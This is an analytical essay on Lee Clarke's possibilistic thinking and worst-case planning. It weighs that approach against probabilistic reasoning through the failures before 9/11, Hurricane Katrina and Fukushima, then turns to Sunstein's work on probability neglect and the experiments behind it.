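# Possibilistic thinking and worst-case planning, from disaster sociology to AI emergencies

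## What possibilistic thinking is

Possibilistic thinking is a way of reasoning about an uncertain future that starts from what could happen and how much harm it would do, and sets that question beside the more usual one of how likely the event is. The name is Lee Clarke's. Clarke, whom Rutgers University lists as a professor emeritus of sociology, studies organisations, failure and disaster. He had earlier written a book about "fantasy documents", official plans that reassure the public but that nobody could carry out. (Formal possibility theory, a branch of mathematics, is a separate subject.)

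Clarke (2005) argued in *Worst Cases* that disasters are a normal part of life, and that modern societies create the conditions for larger ones by concentrating people and hazards and by making everything depend on everything else. He partly blamed poor preparation on what he calls probabilism, the view that rational thought about an uncertain future must take the form of probabilities. In "Possibilistic Thinking", an article in the academic journal *Social Research*, Clarke (2008) argued that large disasters provide no "meaningful distribution of events that would approximate a normal curve", so anyone thinking about them should reason from consequences as well as probabilities.

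### The basic terms

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is. If a river has flooded a town in 5 of the past 100 years, and nothing about the river or the town has changed, a planner can put the chance of a flood next year at about 0.05, or 5 per cent.

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If the flood would cost $40 million, the expected loss is $2 million a year, and a wall that prevents it is worth building if it costs less than that a year. Sandman (2004), a consultant on risk communication, gives an extreme example. A technology with one chance in a million of killing ten million people has an expected toll of ten deaths, the same as a technology that is certain to kill ten. He observes that hardly anyone thinks this way, and that most people conclude the first technology will probably kill nobody and just might kill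 ten million. They have noticed a difference that the average leaves out. Because the first technology will kill either nobody or ten million, a health service that prepares mortuary space for ten is planning for an outcome that will not occur.

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which no one can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes. In *Why we struggle with our roulette wheel world*, the economist John Kay contrasts a magnitude 9 earthquake in Japan, whose likelihood people can sensibly discuss, with the asbestos injury claims that brought an insurance market close to collapse. Those claims arose under policies written decades earlier, when nobody suspected the danger, so underwriters at the time had no known risk to assign a probability to.

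A planner's worst case is the most harmful outcome the planner treats as possible, and where to draw that line is a choice. In the publisher's description of *Worst Cases*, a single freight car of chlorine derails outside Los Angeles and kills seven million people. In *Disaster Could Have Been Far Worse, Says Sociologist Who Thinks New Orleans 'Lucked Out'* (Howard, 2005), an interview for the Chronicle of Higher Education, Clarke said that one such car puts four million people at risk, which is a smaller number and a much milder outcome. Such figures depend on wind, population and the speed of the leak, and someone has to decide how bad to make each of them.

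The precautionary principle is a family of principles holding that lack of proof of harm is no reason to withhold protection. A regulator applies it by restricting a pesticide while toxicity studies are still inconclusive. *New Approaches to Analyzing Uncertainty*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, says the principle gives some guidance about potential disasters with unknown probabilities but criticizes its lack of specificity. Possibilistic thinking differs from the principle because it concerns what to think through before deciding, rather than when to act. The two overlap, however. *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, by the sociologist Frank Furedi, quotes the French theorist François Ewald's view that precaution "invites one to consider the worst hypothesis" in any business decision.

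### The airliner and the insurance policy

Clarke likes to explain his idea with the example of an airliner. Passengers board commercial flights because they know crashes are very rare. They also know what happens if the aircraft gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. In the University of Chicago Press's *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he called it "reasonable to worry about both".

This example is consistent with expected-loss reasoning. A passenger can multiply a tiny probability by a very large loss, find the product small beside the value of the trip, and fly. The example does defeat a cruder rule, that if the chance is really low, you need not worry about it very much. Clarke described this rule to Howard as probabilism in normal language. Someone who follows it considers only the probability and ignores the size of the loss. Clarke therefore uses "probabilism" for both a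 philosophical view about rationality and a bad habit, and an objection to the habit does not refute the view.

Clarke also gave Howard a sharper version, saying that once the plane is in a lot of trouble, "it's not the probabilities that matter, it's the possibilities." But probabilities still matter at that point, though the relevant ones have changed. A pilot with failed engines who must choose between a distant runway and a nearby river is comparing the chances of survival given the failure (conditional probabilities) and would be foolish to ignore them. Clarke's example is still partly right, because the small chance of an accident doesn't help anyone decide what to do during one. That chance helps an airline decide how much to spend on life vests and drills, but planners work out what a drill should contain by imagining that the accident has already begun.

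His other favourite example is life insurance. You will probably not die today, but if you hold a policy you are in effect betting the company that you will, and people consider parents without one irresponsible. The insurer uses probability when it sets premiums from mortality tables, and a little arithmetic with invented figures shows that the buyer must consider it too.

Suppose a parent has one chance in 1,000 of dying this year and a life insurance policy would pay the family $500,000. The expected payout is $500. The insurer charges $650 to cover its costs and make a profit, so the family loses $150 a year on average. Buying still makes sense, because the family would need each dollar more if the parent died. Economists express this with a utility function, which converts money into well-being. A common choice is the logarithm, under which every halving of wealth hurts equally. If the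 family's resources are worth $1,000,000 with the parent alive and $100,000 without, the policy is worth buying under this function at any premium up to about $1,790. At one chance in 2,000 the limit drops to about $895, and at one in a million it is under $2. The severity of the loss explains why the family will pay more than the expected payout, but the amount it will pay is still almost proportional to the probability.

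Insurance is also an awkward example for Clarke because insurers have excellent records of human deaths, and his complaint about large disasters is that no comparable records exist.

### Disasters without a distribution

That complaint is stronger than either illustration. The normal curve is the bell shape that human heights follow. Most cases lie near the average, and extremes become rare so quickly that you can learn nearly everything about the distribution from a moderate sample. Large disasters are few and unlike one another, and their causes change while the record accumulates. In the University of Chicago Press interview, Clarke mentions the pools where nuclear plants keep old fuel rods. A disaster at one of these pools, through failure or attack, was impossible sixty years earlier, so no count of past events could have included it.

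Still, a hazard that doesn't follow a normal curve may follow some other distribution. Legal Planet points out that policy analysis often assumes a "thin" tail, meaning that extreme harms are very unlikely. Some hazards may have fat tails instead. Suppose that each tenfold rise in the death toll makes an event only ten times rarer. Then disasters that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people contribute as much to the long-run toll as those that kill between 10 and 100, and a century of records that happens to contain no large disaster will badly understate the average. A probabilist can accept this and use a distribution with a fatter tail. Probabilities can handle hazards like Kay's earthquake, whether or not they follow a normal curve. Clarke's premise calls for some other way of reasoning only in cases like Kay's asbestos claims, which probabilities can't handle.

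Even in these cases, a probabilist can use probabilities to express a person's degree of belief, which doesn't require records, and an underwriter can always be pressed to name odds. But odds on a harm that nobody has thought of don't refer to any particular event. Where experts can name the harm but have no basis for a number, the figure they give may reflect the experts more than the hazard.

### Complement, replacement or fallback

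Clarke's thesis can be read in three ways. Possibilistic thinking could complement probabilistic thinking, so that planners would weigh both likelihood and consequences in every case. It could replace probabilistic thinking, so that planners would decide by consequences alone. Or it could be a fallback that planners use only where the probabilities are unreliable.

Clarke consistently presents possibilistic thinking as a complement to probabilistic thinking. In the abstract of the 2008 article, he writes that it can "helpfully complement" probabilistic thinking "while not ignoring" how likely events are. In the book's second chapter, he grants that we need probabilistic thinking but warns against concentrating on it so hard that we forget the possibilities, and in the last chapter he recommends using probabilism wisely. When Howard asked whether constant thought of the worst would leave people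 paralysed by fear, Clarke answered that he was not suggesting "that we throw out probabilism, only that we have a balance."

Clarke's shorter formulas are ambiguous. In a summary of the book for his department's website, he wrote that worst-case thinking "emphasizes consequences over probabilities". He used nearly the same words in *Worst Case Katrina* (2005), an essay written for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) within days of the hurricane, although he also wrote there that using probabilities is important, for instance when forecasters assign them to a storm's possible paths. "Over" can mean that consequences deserve more attention than they now get, or that they take priority whenever the two conflict. A reader who has just seen the remark about the troubled airliner will probably take it the second way. Howard came close to that reading when she reported that Clarke wanted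 policy makers to look hard at worst cases "instead of weighing the probabilities".

Critics of possibilistic thinking object to its replacing probabilistic thinking. In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security technologist Schneier (2010) describes a society that has repudiated probabilistic thinking and speculates about what could possibly go wrong because it cannot know what is likely to. Furedi likewise describes a shift from probabilistic to possibilistic risk management, which he thinks rests on a loss of confidence in knowledge itself. Both are describing a public mood and the policies that follow from it. Their objections do not apply to a planner who asks both what is possible and what is likely, though they may well apply to officials who borrow Clarke's slogans without his qualifications.

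Possibility fails quickly as a replacement for probability in making decisions, as Clarke's own example shows. He told Howard that a possibilistic thinker watching the storm approach would have evacuated New Orleans on the Thursday. But the storm could also have turned right and gone back to Tampa, and possibility alone gives no basis for choosing which city to evacuate. Clarke conceded that acting on this approach "is going to cost us," since some evacuations would be false alarms.

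Clarke's main argument best supports using possibilistic thinking as a fallback. If the trouble with probabilism is that large disasters offer no usable distribution, then possibilistic thinking belongs where the distribution is missing, which excludes air travel and life insurance, where statistics are abundant. But Clarke does not restrict it this way. He finds individuals and organisations thinking possibilistically throughout ordinary life, whether or not they recognise it, and these examples suggest a complement to probabilism instead. He also does not say how much weight consequences should have in the "balance" between the two. Expected loss (adjusted, as in the insurance example, for the severity of ruin) already supplies that weight when good probabilities exist, but without them the word "balance" gives very little guidance.

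Consequence-first reasoning can improve the estimate of a loss, even for a planner who believes in expected loss. In one of Clarke's imagined future worst cases, an object from space explodes over Karachi with the force of a five-megaton bomb and kills five million people. Pakistan is in the middle of a dispute with India over Kashmir, and Pakistani officers mistake the explosion for an Indian attack. Millions more die in a five-minute war. An analyst who multiplied the chance of an impact by the deaths from the blast would have left out the war. The same reasoning can also identify essential workers whom an estimate of the event's likelihood would not. Clarke says in the University of Chicago Press interview that undertakers become as critical as the power grid in a severe flu epidemic, and that first-grade teachers do too if a toxic cloud drifts towards a city.

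### What counts as the worst

A planner looking for worst cases needs to know what makes one outcome worse than another. Clarke says this is "ultimately a matter of culture" because people judge real or imagined events to be the worst by some benchmark, and the ranking changes with the benchmark.

Clarke's own list, *The Worst Cases in History*, uses different criteria for different entries. It includes the influenza of 1918 for its death toll, usually estimated at 40 million. Tambora, a volcano that exploded in 1815, is an example of a disaster with global reach. It killed 92,000 people, most of them by starvation in the cold that followed. The attacks of 9/11 are included for their cultural and political significance. A cargo plane carrying most of the ingredients of a nerve gas hit an apartment block near Amsterdam in 1992. It killed comparatively few people, but Clarke includes it "because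 it is so bizarre". He calls the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island "our best worst case", although nobody died, because it turned the American public against nuclear power and forced regulators to oversee the industry properly.

John Wilson, who reviewed the book for Christianity Today, objected that Clarke's use of the term stretches from the explosion of the airship Hindenburg to the extinction of the human race, and that "a notion so elastic has little purchase." Wilson found the book more timely when he returned to it in First Things' *Worst Cases* (2021), after the publisher reissued it during the pandemic. His objection is fair if the book is read as a manual. A sociologist who studies how people come to call an event the worst has to follow their usage, but a planner has a budget to divide. If the planner measures harm in deaths, the money goes to influenza; if the measure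 is lost public trust, some of it goes to a reactor accident that may kill no one. The planner has to choose and state the measure first, or picking a worst case will mean adopting one without noticing.

Clarke's website defines worst cases as "instances of calamity that are beyond imagination", which would also put them beyond planning. Yet he called Katrina an easy case, one that people had predicted. The SSRC essay reconciles the two by explaining that Katrina was a worst case because it exceeded the imaginations of the officials in charge, even though other people had imagined it.

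### Telling a good "what if" from a bad one

Clarke knew that undisciplined imagination can produce any disaster one likes. The 2008 article proposes several conceptual tools meant to discipline the possibilistic approach. The book had already explained, in its third chapter, how to tell a good "what if" from a bad one. Its closing recommendations include the wise use of counterfactuals, which are questions about how a past event would have gone if some fact had been different.

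One of the questions on Clarke's list concerns a train carrying dangerous materials that caught fire in a tunnel under Baltimore in July 2001. Clarke thinks only luck prevented a large loss of life, and he asks what would have happened if the train had been carrying high-level nuclear waste. American rules required waste containers to withstand 1,475 degrees Fahrenheit for thirty minutes. By the most conservative estimate Clarke cites, the fire burned at 1,500 degrees for twenty-four hours. Because the question changes only the cargo and keeps the real tunnel and fire, an engineer can compare the answer with a written standard and dispute the temperatures if they are wrong.

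The Karachi story requires much more to happen. The asteroid has to hit a city, although most of the earth is ocean, the impact has to come during a crisis, and officers have to misread it and fire. Each added condition can only lower the probability of the whole story, however vivid it becomes. The story may still deserve a planner's attention, because a mistaken launch could have other causes, and a measure against mistaken launches would help with all of them.

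## What went wrong before 9/11, Katrina and Fukushima

Clarke uses imagined disasters to show how someone might reason about the worst. To support his claim that officials neglect such reasoning, he cites the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, the sociologist Charles Perrow extended the argument to nuclear power.

Officials can be unprepared for a disaster because none of them thought of it, because someone did but colleagues dismissed the idea as unlikely, or because they took the danger seriously but didn't do the work. Clarke's remedy, which is to examine the consequences closely even when the odds seem low, is meant for the second problem. How far these disasters support him depends on how often officials dismissed the danger as unlikely.

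### Aircraft as weapons

The 9/11 Commission counted more than 2,600 dead at the World Trade Center, 125 at the Pentagon and 256 on the four planes. In the chapter *Foresight-and Hindsight* of its report, the commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. People usually remember the failure of imagination, but the chapter also contains plenty of evidence that people had already thought of using an aircraft as a weapon.

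In 1994 an Algerian group hijacked an airliner, most likely to blow it up over Paris but possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. Early in 1995 an accomplice in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and his partner had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 American intelligence agencies heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. A month later they circulated a report of a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city, but nobody could corroborate either report.

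Also in 1998, Richard Clarke, the White House official in charge of counterterrorism (not to be confused with Lee Clarke), ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need rules of engagement from the president and had no mechanism for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear answer.

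Several officials did judge how likely such an attack was. In August 1999 the intelligence office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the ways Osama bin Laden's organisation might seize a plane. The analysts judged it unlikely because they assumed that hijackers would want to bargain for the release of prisoners, which they could not do in a suicide attack. That reasoning was sound if new hijackers wanted what earlier ones had wanted, but groups in the Middle East were already using suicide truck bombs, and the analysts had little reason to be confident about al Qaeda's aims. At the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), someone proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. Planners dropped the idea early, partly because they found it too unrealistic and partly because it would distract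 from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

The man who led analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center until 1999 argued more generally that it would be a mistake to organise counterterrorism around "catastrophic" or "super" terrorism, because such labels did not represent most of the terrorism the country was likely to face, or most of its costs. This was a reasonable description of the record before 9/11, when al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. On the morning of 9/11 they killed about sixty times that number of people. Terrorism is a hazard with a fat tail, meaning that a single rare event can do far more harm than all the earlier ones combined.

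Since Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies had developed a method for anticipating surprise attacks. Analysts work out how an enemy might attack, identify signs that would reveal the most dangerous plans, collect intelligence on those signs, and arrange defences. The commission's strongest criticism was that the Counterterrorist Center did not apply this method to attacks using aircraft. The commission believed that if the Center's analysts had tried to plan such an attack themselves, they would soon have noticed that the plotters needed a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet, and that flight schools were therefore worth watching. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorist interest in flight training in Arizona. In August agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota, and the head of the CIA received a briefing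 titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Neither the report nor the briefing set off a warning, because no one had asked for information of that kind. The commission concluded that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried."

No one examined how to stop a suicide hijacking on board, either. The 9/11 Commission thought a serious study could have led the FAA to harden cockpit doors, put air marshals on domestic flights and warn crews about a kind of hijacking they had not been trained for.

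Imagination did fail in one important respect, the number of deaths. A week before the attacks, even Richard Clarke, the government's most persistent worrier, wrote of "hundreds" of Americans killed, not thousands, when he asked the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, to picture the day after a strike.

### The New Orleans levees

Before Katrina, engineers and legislators had to choose how strong a storm the levees should withstand, and emergency officials had to prepare for a stronger one.

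Congress authorised the levee project after Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965. As The Lens reported in *New Orleans’ flood protection system* (2014), the law called for protection against the most severe weather considered "reasonably characteristic" of the region. The phrase came from the definition of the standard project hurricane, a model storm that the Army Corps of Engineers used to set the height of the walls. The Corps expected a storm that severe about once in 200 years. Congress amended the law seven times between 1974 and 2000 but never changed the standard.

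The Weather Bureau had also defined a worse storm, the "probable maximum hurricane", which had lower central pressure than the standard storm. According to *The New Orleans Hurricane Protection System*, by a review panel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), it was based on the most severe conditions that were "reasonably possible". The Corps therefore chose between a "characteristic" and a "possible" worst case on the basis of likelihood. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of the House committee that investigated Katrina, quotes the Corps' district commander telling a hearing in 1978 that economists had favoured a lower and cheaper level of protection. The Corps used the standard project hurricane because lives were at stake.

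Still, a storm expected once in 200 years has about an 18 per cent chance of occurring at least once in forty years, the time between Betsy and Katrina. The meteorologists had also based the original criteria on hurricanes between 1900 and 1956, which left out Betsy. By 2005, ENR reported in *Stopping Another National Disaster* (2006), the standard storm was more frequent than a 1-in-100-year event. At 1 in 100 a year, the chance over forty years is about 33 per cent.

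But a stronger standard might not have saved the city, because parts of the system did not meet the existing one. ASCE's panel found that four floodwalls gave way before the water reached the top. Three of them lined canals open to Lake Pontchartrain, where the water peaked at nearly 12 feet. The Corps had calculated a maximum surge of 11.2 feet for that shore. Builders had also set the structures along these canals 1 to 2 feet too low because they confused two ways of measuring elevation. Engineers can make errors like these even when they design for the worst possible storm.

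### Hurricane Pam

Emergency officials knew that a stronger storm could flood New Orleans. In August 2000 the Army Corps of Engineers produced a plan for pumping the city dry after a category 4 or 5 hurricane had overtopped and perhaps breached the levees. The Corps had also discussed studying how to strengthen the levees, but according to the House Select Committee on Katrina, it never formally undertook the study.

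That same month Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to fund a planning exercise. A hurricane had narrowly missed the city in 1998. Susan Collins, chairman of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, said at its 2006 hearing *Preparing for a Catastrophe* that FEMA delayed for years and then reduced the money. She said that to fit the smaller budget, state officials left out evacuation before the storm and the possibility that levees would breach instead of merely overflowing.

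The exercise, called Hurricane Pam, began in Baton Rouge in July 2004 and brought together about 300 federal, state and local officials. In the scenario, a slow category 3 hurricane with winds of 120 miles an hour put 10 to 20 feet of water in New Orleans. Madhu Beriwal, whose company ran the exercise for FEMA, described the design to CBS News as "a worst-case but plausible storm". Over eight days the officials worked through the consequences and began writing plans for tasks including search and rescue, shelters and medical care. They were practicing possibilistic thinking, since they assumed that the disaster had happened and asked what people would need.

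The planners did not finish in time. A session planned for September 2004 was delayed. Officials held a workshop that November, but Collins said the critical workshops did not resume until late July 2005. The last ended on 24 August, five days before Katrina reached Louisiana. In her statement for *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, Beriwal (2006) listed the subjects the group had postponed, including security, communications, and command and control. Nobody had trained with the plan or tested it. The House committee later blamed disjointed decisions and poor information for prolonging the disaster, so some of the postponed subjects were the ones responders needed most.

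The exercise projected 61,290 deaths. The Independent Levee Investigation Team's *Findings and Recommendations* (2006) gave the official count, eleven months after the storm, as 1,293 deaths in New Orleans and southern Louisiana and 306 in southern Mississippi. Beriwal attributed the difference to evacuation. Her company had assumed that 36 per cent of the region's 1.9 million residents and visitors would leave, but 80 to 90 per cent of residents left before Katrina.

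Evacuation cannot fully explain why Katrina killed far fewer people than Pam projected. Pam's figures imply that about 5 per cent of the people who stayed would die. If 10 to 20 per cent of 1.9 million people stayed for Katrina, that rate would have meant between 9,600 and 19,000 deaths. Katrina moved faster than the imaginary storm and passed to the east of the city, which would account for some of the gap, and the model may also have been too pessimistic. Other projections were much closer. The company expected 55,000 people in public shelters before landfall, and about 60,000 came. It expected 234,000 collapsed buildings, and the storm destroyed about 250,000 homes. Planners could have used those figures even though the projected death toll was nearly fifty times the actual one.

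Beriwal had an interest in defending her company's work, but some of the unfinished plan was evidently useful. Rescuers in Katrina used an arrangement that the participants in Pam had devised. They took people by boat and helicopter to the nearest high ground, where others collected them.

Some people did not receive the warnings about Katrina, or did not take them in. Joseph Lieberman said at a Senate hearing that a report warning of severe flooding "and/or levee breaching" reached the White House Situation Room at 1:47 a.m. on the day of the storm. Three days after the storm, President Bush said he didn't think anyone had anticipated the breach of the levees.

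### The wave at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant lost the power it needed to cool its reactors, and three of them melted down. Three weeks later, *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (Perrow, 2011) blamed a "probabilistic" approach to risk and recommended that the industry also adopt the one Clarke calls possibilistic, in which "things that never happened before are possible". Perrow's main evidence came from Tsuneo Futami, the plant's director in the late 1990s, who said that engineers could work only from precedent, that there was none, and that the thought of a tsunami had never crossed his mind.

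The Jogan tsunami of 869 was a precedent. It flooded the plains around Sendai, in the same region, as Funabashi and Dickson recount in *Fukushima*, an article that draws on the government's investigation and an independent one. Perrow also lists more recent warnings. A group of Japanese engineers raised the danger in 2002. In 2003 a member of parliament discussed it at least 20 times with the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), because the reactors were required to withstand a tsunami of only 19 feet. In 2006 a seismologist resigned from a nuclear safety board over its lack of attention to earthquakes and tsunamis. The original designers had expected no wave higher than 10.5 feet. Perrow's early estimate of the actual wave was 30 to 46 feet, and later measurements put it near the top of that range.

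Officials and managers had judged the danger small. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission accepted that a tsunami might damage parts of a plant but concluded that "no radiological hazard would be likely". Funabashi and Dickson write that TEPCO's nuclear division knew large tsunamis could strike Fukushima, and that the company dismissed the risk as "academic".

In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a large earthquake off Fukushima could send water as high as 15.7 metres, or just over 51 feet. Managers regarded this as a trial calculation based on an unproven assumption. They asked an engineering society to study the question further and built no new sea defences while they waited.

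Perrow reports that Fukushima's backup generators were apparently in a basement that could flood, and he argues that protecting them would have cost little. Japanese regulations did not cover severe accidents, so the operator decided what measures, if any, to take against them. An off-site centre built to direct the emergency response had no air filters, and the earthquake and tsunami put it out of action anyway.

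The Onagawa nuclear plant, further up the coast and closer to the earthquake, survived a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it 14.8 metres above the sea, when engineers expected a wave there of only about 3 metres. Luck helped too, since one of the plant's outside power lines kept working, but the company's planners had chosen the height deliberately after taking account of historical tsunamis, including the one in 869.

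Perrow concedes too much in granting that the probability of serious tsunami damage at Fukushima was "extremely small". Funabashi and Dickson say that Japanese plants formerly had to withstand natural hazards that occur once in 1,000 years, and the Jogan tsunami struck 1,142 years before 2011. One event is a weak basis for a rate. But if a wave of that size comes about once in 1,000 years, a plant that runs for forty years has about a 4 per cent chance of being hit by one, which hardly anyone would call extremely small for a reactor.

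Perrow's better argument is that the forty years of successful operation manufacturers cited mean little, because there are too few reactors, of too many designs. He is right about reactors, but earthquakes and tsunamis have a much longer history, and many of his own warnings come from it. Those warnings suggest that TEPCO had enough evidence to estimate the danger and did not want the estimate.

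In a second article that year, *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow went further and argued that some complex systems are too dangerous to exist. This differs from Clarke's claim, because someone can think carefully about the worst a reactor could do and still decide to build it, with the generators on higher ground.

### What supports Clarke

Very few of these failures began because nobody had thought of the danger. Two examples are Futami and the commission on aviation security that Vice President Al Gore led in 1996, which consulted widely and did not mention suicide hijackings. Both needed a better list of what could go wrong. Anyone who uses probabilities needs one too, because people can't assign a probability to an event they haven't listed. Clarke's approach may help people make the list, but these cases are not an argument against using probabilities.

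The unfinished plan for New Orleans is also a weak argument against them. Officials had a projection of more than 60,000 deaths. According to Collins, delay and lack of money stopped the work, and a scientist who helped design Pam told investigators that such a storm could "quite easily happen". Still, governments may underfund a project because they privately think the disaster unlikely. Collins hinted at disbelief when she said that Pam should have been called Cassandra, after the mythical prophet whom no one really believed. If she was right, some of the neglect before Katrina supports Clarke's argument, but she did not identify any official who had judged such a storm unlikely.

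Clarke told the University of Chicago Press that Katrina was "predictable and predicted". The House committee used almost the same words and concluded that if 9/11 was a failure of imagination, Katrina was "a failure of initiative". Clarke's complaint that the storm exceeded officials' imaginations fits the president's remark better than the people who attended the Pam exercise. They had done what Clarke recommends but still needed a budget and someone with the authority to finish the plan.

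These cases directly support Clarke's argument only where people stopped thinking about a danger because they judged it unlikely, as the FAA's analysts, NORAD's planners and TEPCO's managers did. None of them appears to have multiplied a probability by a loss. They dismissed an attack as unlikely or unrealistic, or a tsunami as academic. Clarke calls this cruder rule probabilism in normal language, and a careful believer in expected loss would object to it as strongly as he does. The designers of the levees came closest to using probabilities properly. They had a number and gave weight to human life, but the number went out of date and some of the walls were badly built.

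Clarke can fairly claim that judging a disaster unlikely should not have ended the inquiry. An FAA analyst who thought a suicide hijacking unlikely could still have asked what would stop one. The answer, a stronger cockpit door, does not depend on how likely the hijacking is. Similarly, an engineer at TEPCO with a plan of the building could have worked out in an afternoon what would happen to the generators if water came over the wall.

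### The warnings that came to nothing

People study all of these cases because a disaster happened, which makes them flawed evidence. Commissions don't investigate warnings that led to nothing, so nobody compares those warnings with the ones that came true. The 9/11 Commission acknowledged the problem by quoting the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor. She wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it.

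Richard Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of reported threats. Suppose that analysts receive 100,000 reports, of which 10 concern real plots. Even a test that catches 99 per cent of the real plots and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the other reports would flag about 10 real plots and 1,000 false alarms. An official who acted on a flagged report would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

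Officials who judge likelihood well will also sometimes face disaster. If a government correctly decides that each of 1,000 independent dangers has one chance in 1,000 of occurring this year, and ignores them all, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will occur. An inquiry will then find that somebody had called that danger unlikely, even though the judgement was correct. To show that officials dismiss unlikely dangers too readily, Clarke would need to compare how often the dangers they dismissed occurred with how often they should have been expected to, and he cannot do that from three disasters.

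False alarms also do harm, and New Orleans had experienced this before Katrina. An article written nine months before the hurricane, which the House committee quotes, reported that some residents who could afford to leave were staying put because earlier evacuations had gone badly.

The best reply on Clarke's behalf is that much of the neglected work did not require anyone to know which warning was true. A hardened cockpit door protects against any hijacker who wants to fly the plane, whichever report mentions him. Generators on high ground are useful in any flood. An analyst can look for weak points by trying to plan an attack, without believing that any particular plot is real. The number of false reports matters much less for measures like these, because officials don't need a separate precaution against each one.

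The reply is stronger for Katrina and Fukushima than for 9/11. New Orleans lay below sea level, behind walls that the Corps said were "not designed for the largest storms", so officials did not have to pick out the danger from thousands of rumours. The Fukushima plant stood beside the sea, and the company's own engineers had calculated how high the water might rise. One can criticise the officials in both places for work they left undone, whatever happened afterwards, since the Pam plan would have been just as unfinished if Katrina had turned towards Tampa.

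But hindsight also affects the choice of remedies. A hardened cockpit door looks like the obvious precaution now because hijackers got through the old ones. In 1999 an FAA official would have had to compare it with measures against bombs in luggage, which had destroyed airliners before and which the Gore commission considered the main danger. Similarly, the Onagawa plant, the best example of preparing for more than the expected wave, is famous because the tsunami that struck Fukushima also struck it. If a plant had been built just as high on a coast where no great wave ever came, few people would notice it, and those who did would think the extra height was a waste of money.

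## Probability neglect and the case against worst-case thinking

The officials who dismissed a suicide hijacking or a great tsunami considered only its low probability. Critics of worst-case thinking worry about the reverse mistake of considering only how terrible an outcome would be. Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, named this mistake in *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002). He argued that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people think about how bad the outcome would be and much less about how likely it is. He wrote in the year after 9/11, when many Americans had stopped flying and some had bought gas masks.

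People care more about a risk of 1 in 1,000 than about one of 1 in 100,000, but Sunstein says their behaviour changes much less than it should when the odds change. A cautious person might pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900. If the same person would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of that loss, they are ignoring the difference in probability.

Probability neglect is different from overestimating a danger. After reading about a shark attack, swimmers may believe that attacks are more common than they are, because an example comes easily to mind. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, and an accurate figure can in principle correct the mistake. Someone who neglects probability may know the figure and still be just as afraid. Sunstein concedes that outside the laboratory it is usually hard to tell which is happening.

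### What the experiments found

Sunstein's clearest evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, reported in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imaginary study. For some people the study carried a chance of a $20 penalty, and for others a chance of a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock. The median offer to avoid the penalty was $1 at a 1 per cent chance and $18 at a 99 per cent chance. The median offer to avoid the shock was $7 at 1 per cent and $10 at 99 per cent.

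If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered about $7, seventy times as much. They also offered too much to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, but their offer of $1 was only five times the expected loss of 20 cents. However, different people answered at each probability, so nobody could compare the two offers for avoiding a shock and notice how little they differed.

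Sunstein then ran his own experiment, asking 83 law students for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students considered a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and others 1 in 100,000. Half of the questions only mentioned cancer, while the rest described it as "very gruesome and intensely painful". The average offers were as follows.

| Description of the cancer | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
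|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $71.25 | $194.44 | $123.19 (173%) |
| Vivid | $132.95 | $241.30 | $108.35 (81%) |

Sunstein predicted that the tenfold difference in risk would matter less to students who read the vivid description. The percentages fit his prediction, but the difference between them was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it in groups of about twenty people. The two increases are almost the same in dollars. The percentages differ mainly because the vivid description nearly doubled what students offered to remove the smaller risk.

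In the experiment, the students gave too little weight to probability whichever description they read. Across both descriptions, they offered about $104 to remove the smaller risk and $221 to remove one ten times larger. A regulator who set budgets from these answers would spend up to $104 million to prevent one case of cancer from the smaller risk, but only $22 million to prevent one from the larger risk.

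Other studies that Sunstein cites found the same insensitivity without any attempt to arouse emotion. In one, by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, people would on average pay the same premium to insure against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in ten million. In another, people would pay only 20 per cent more to reduce their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000.

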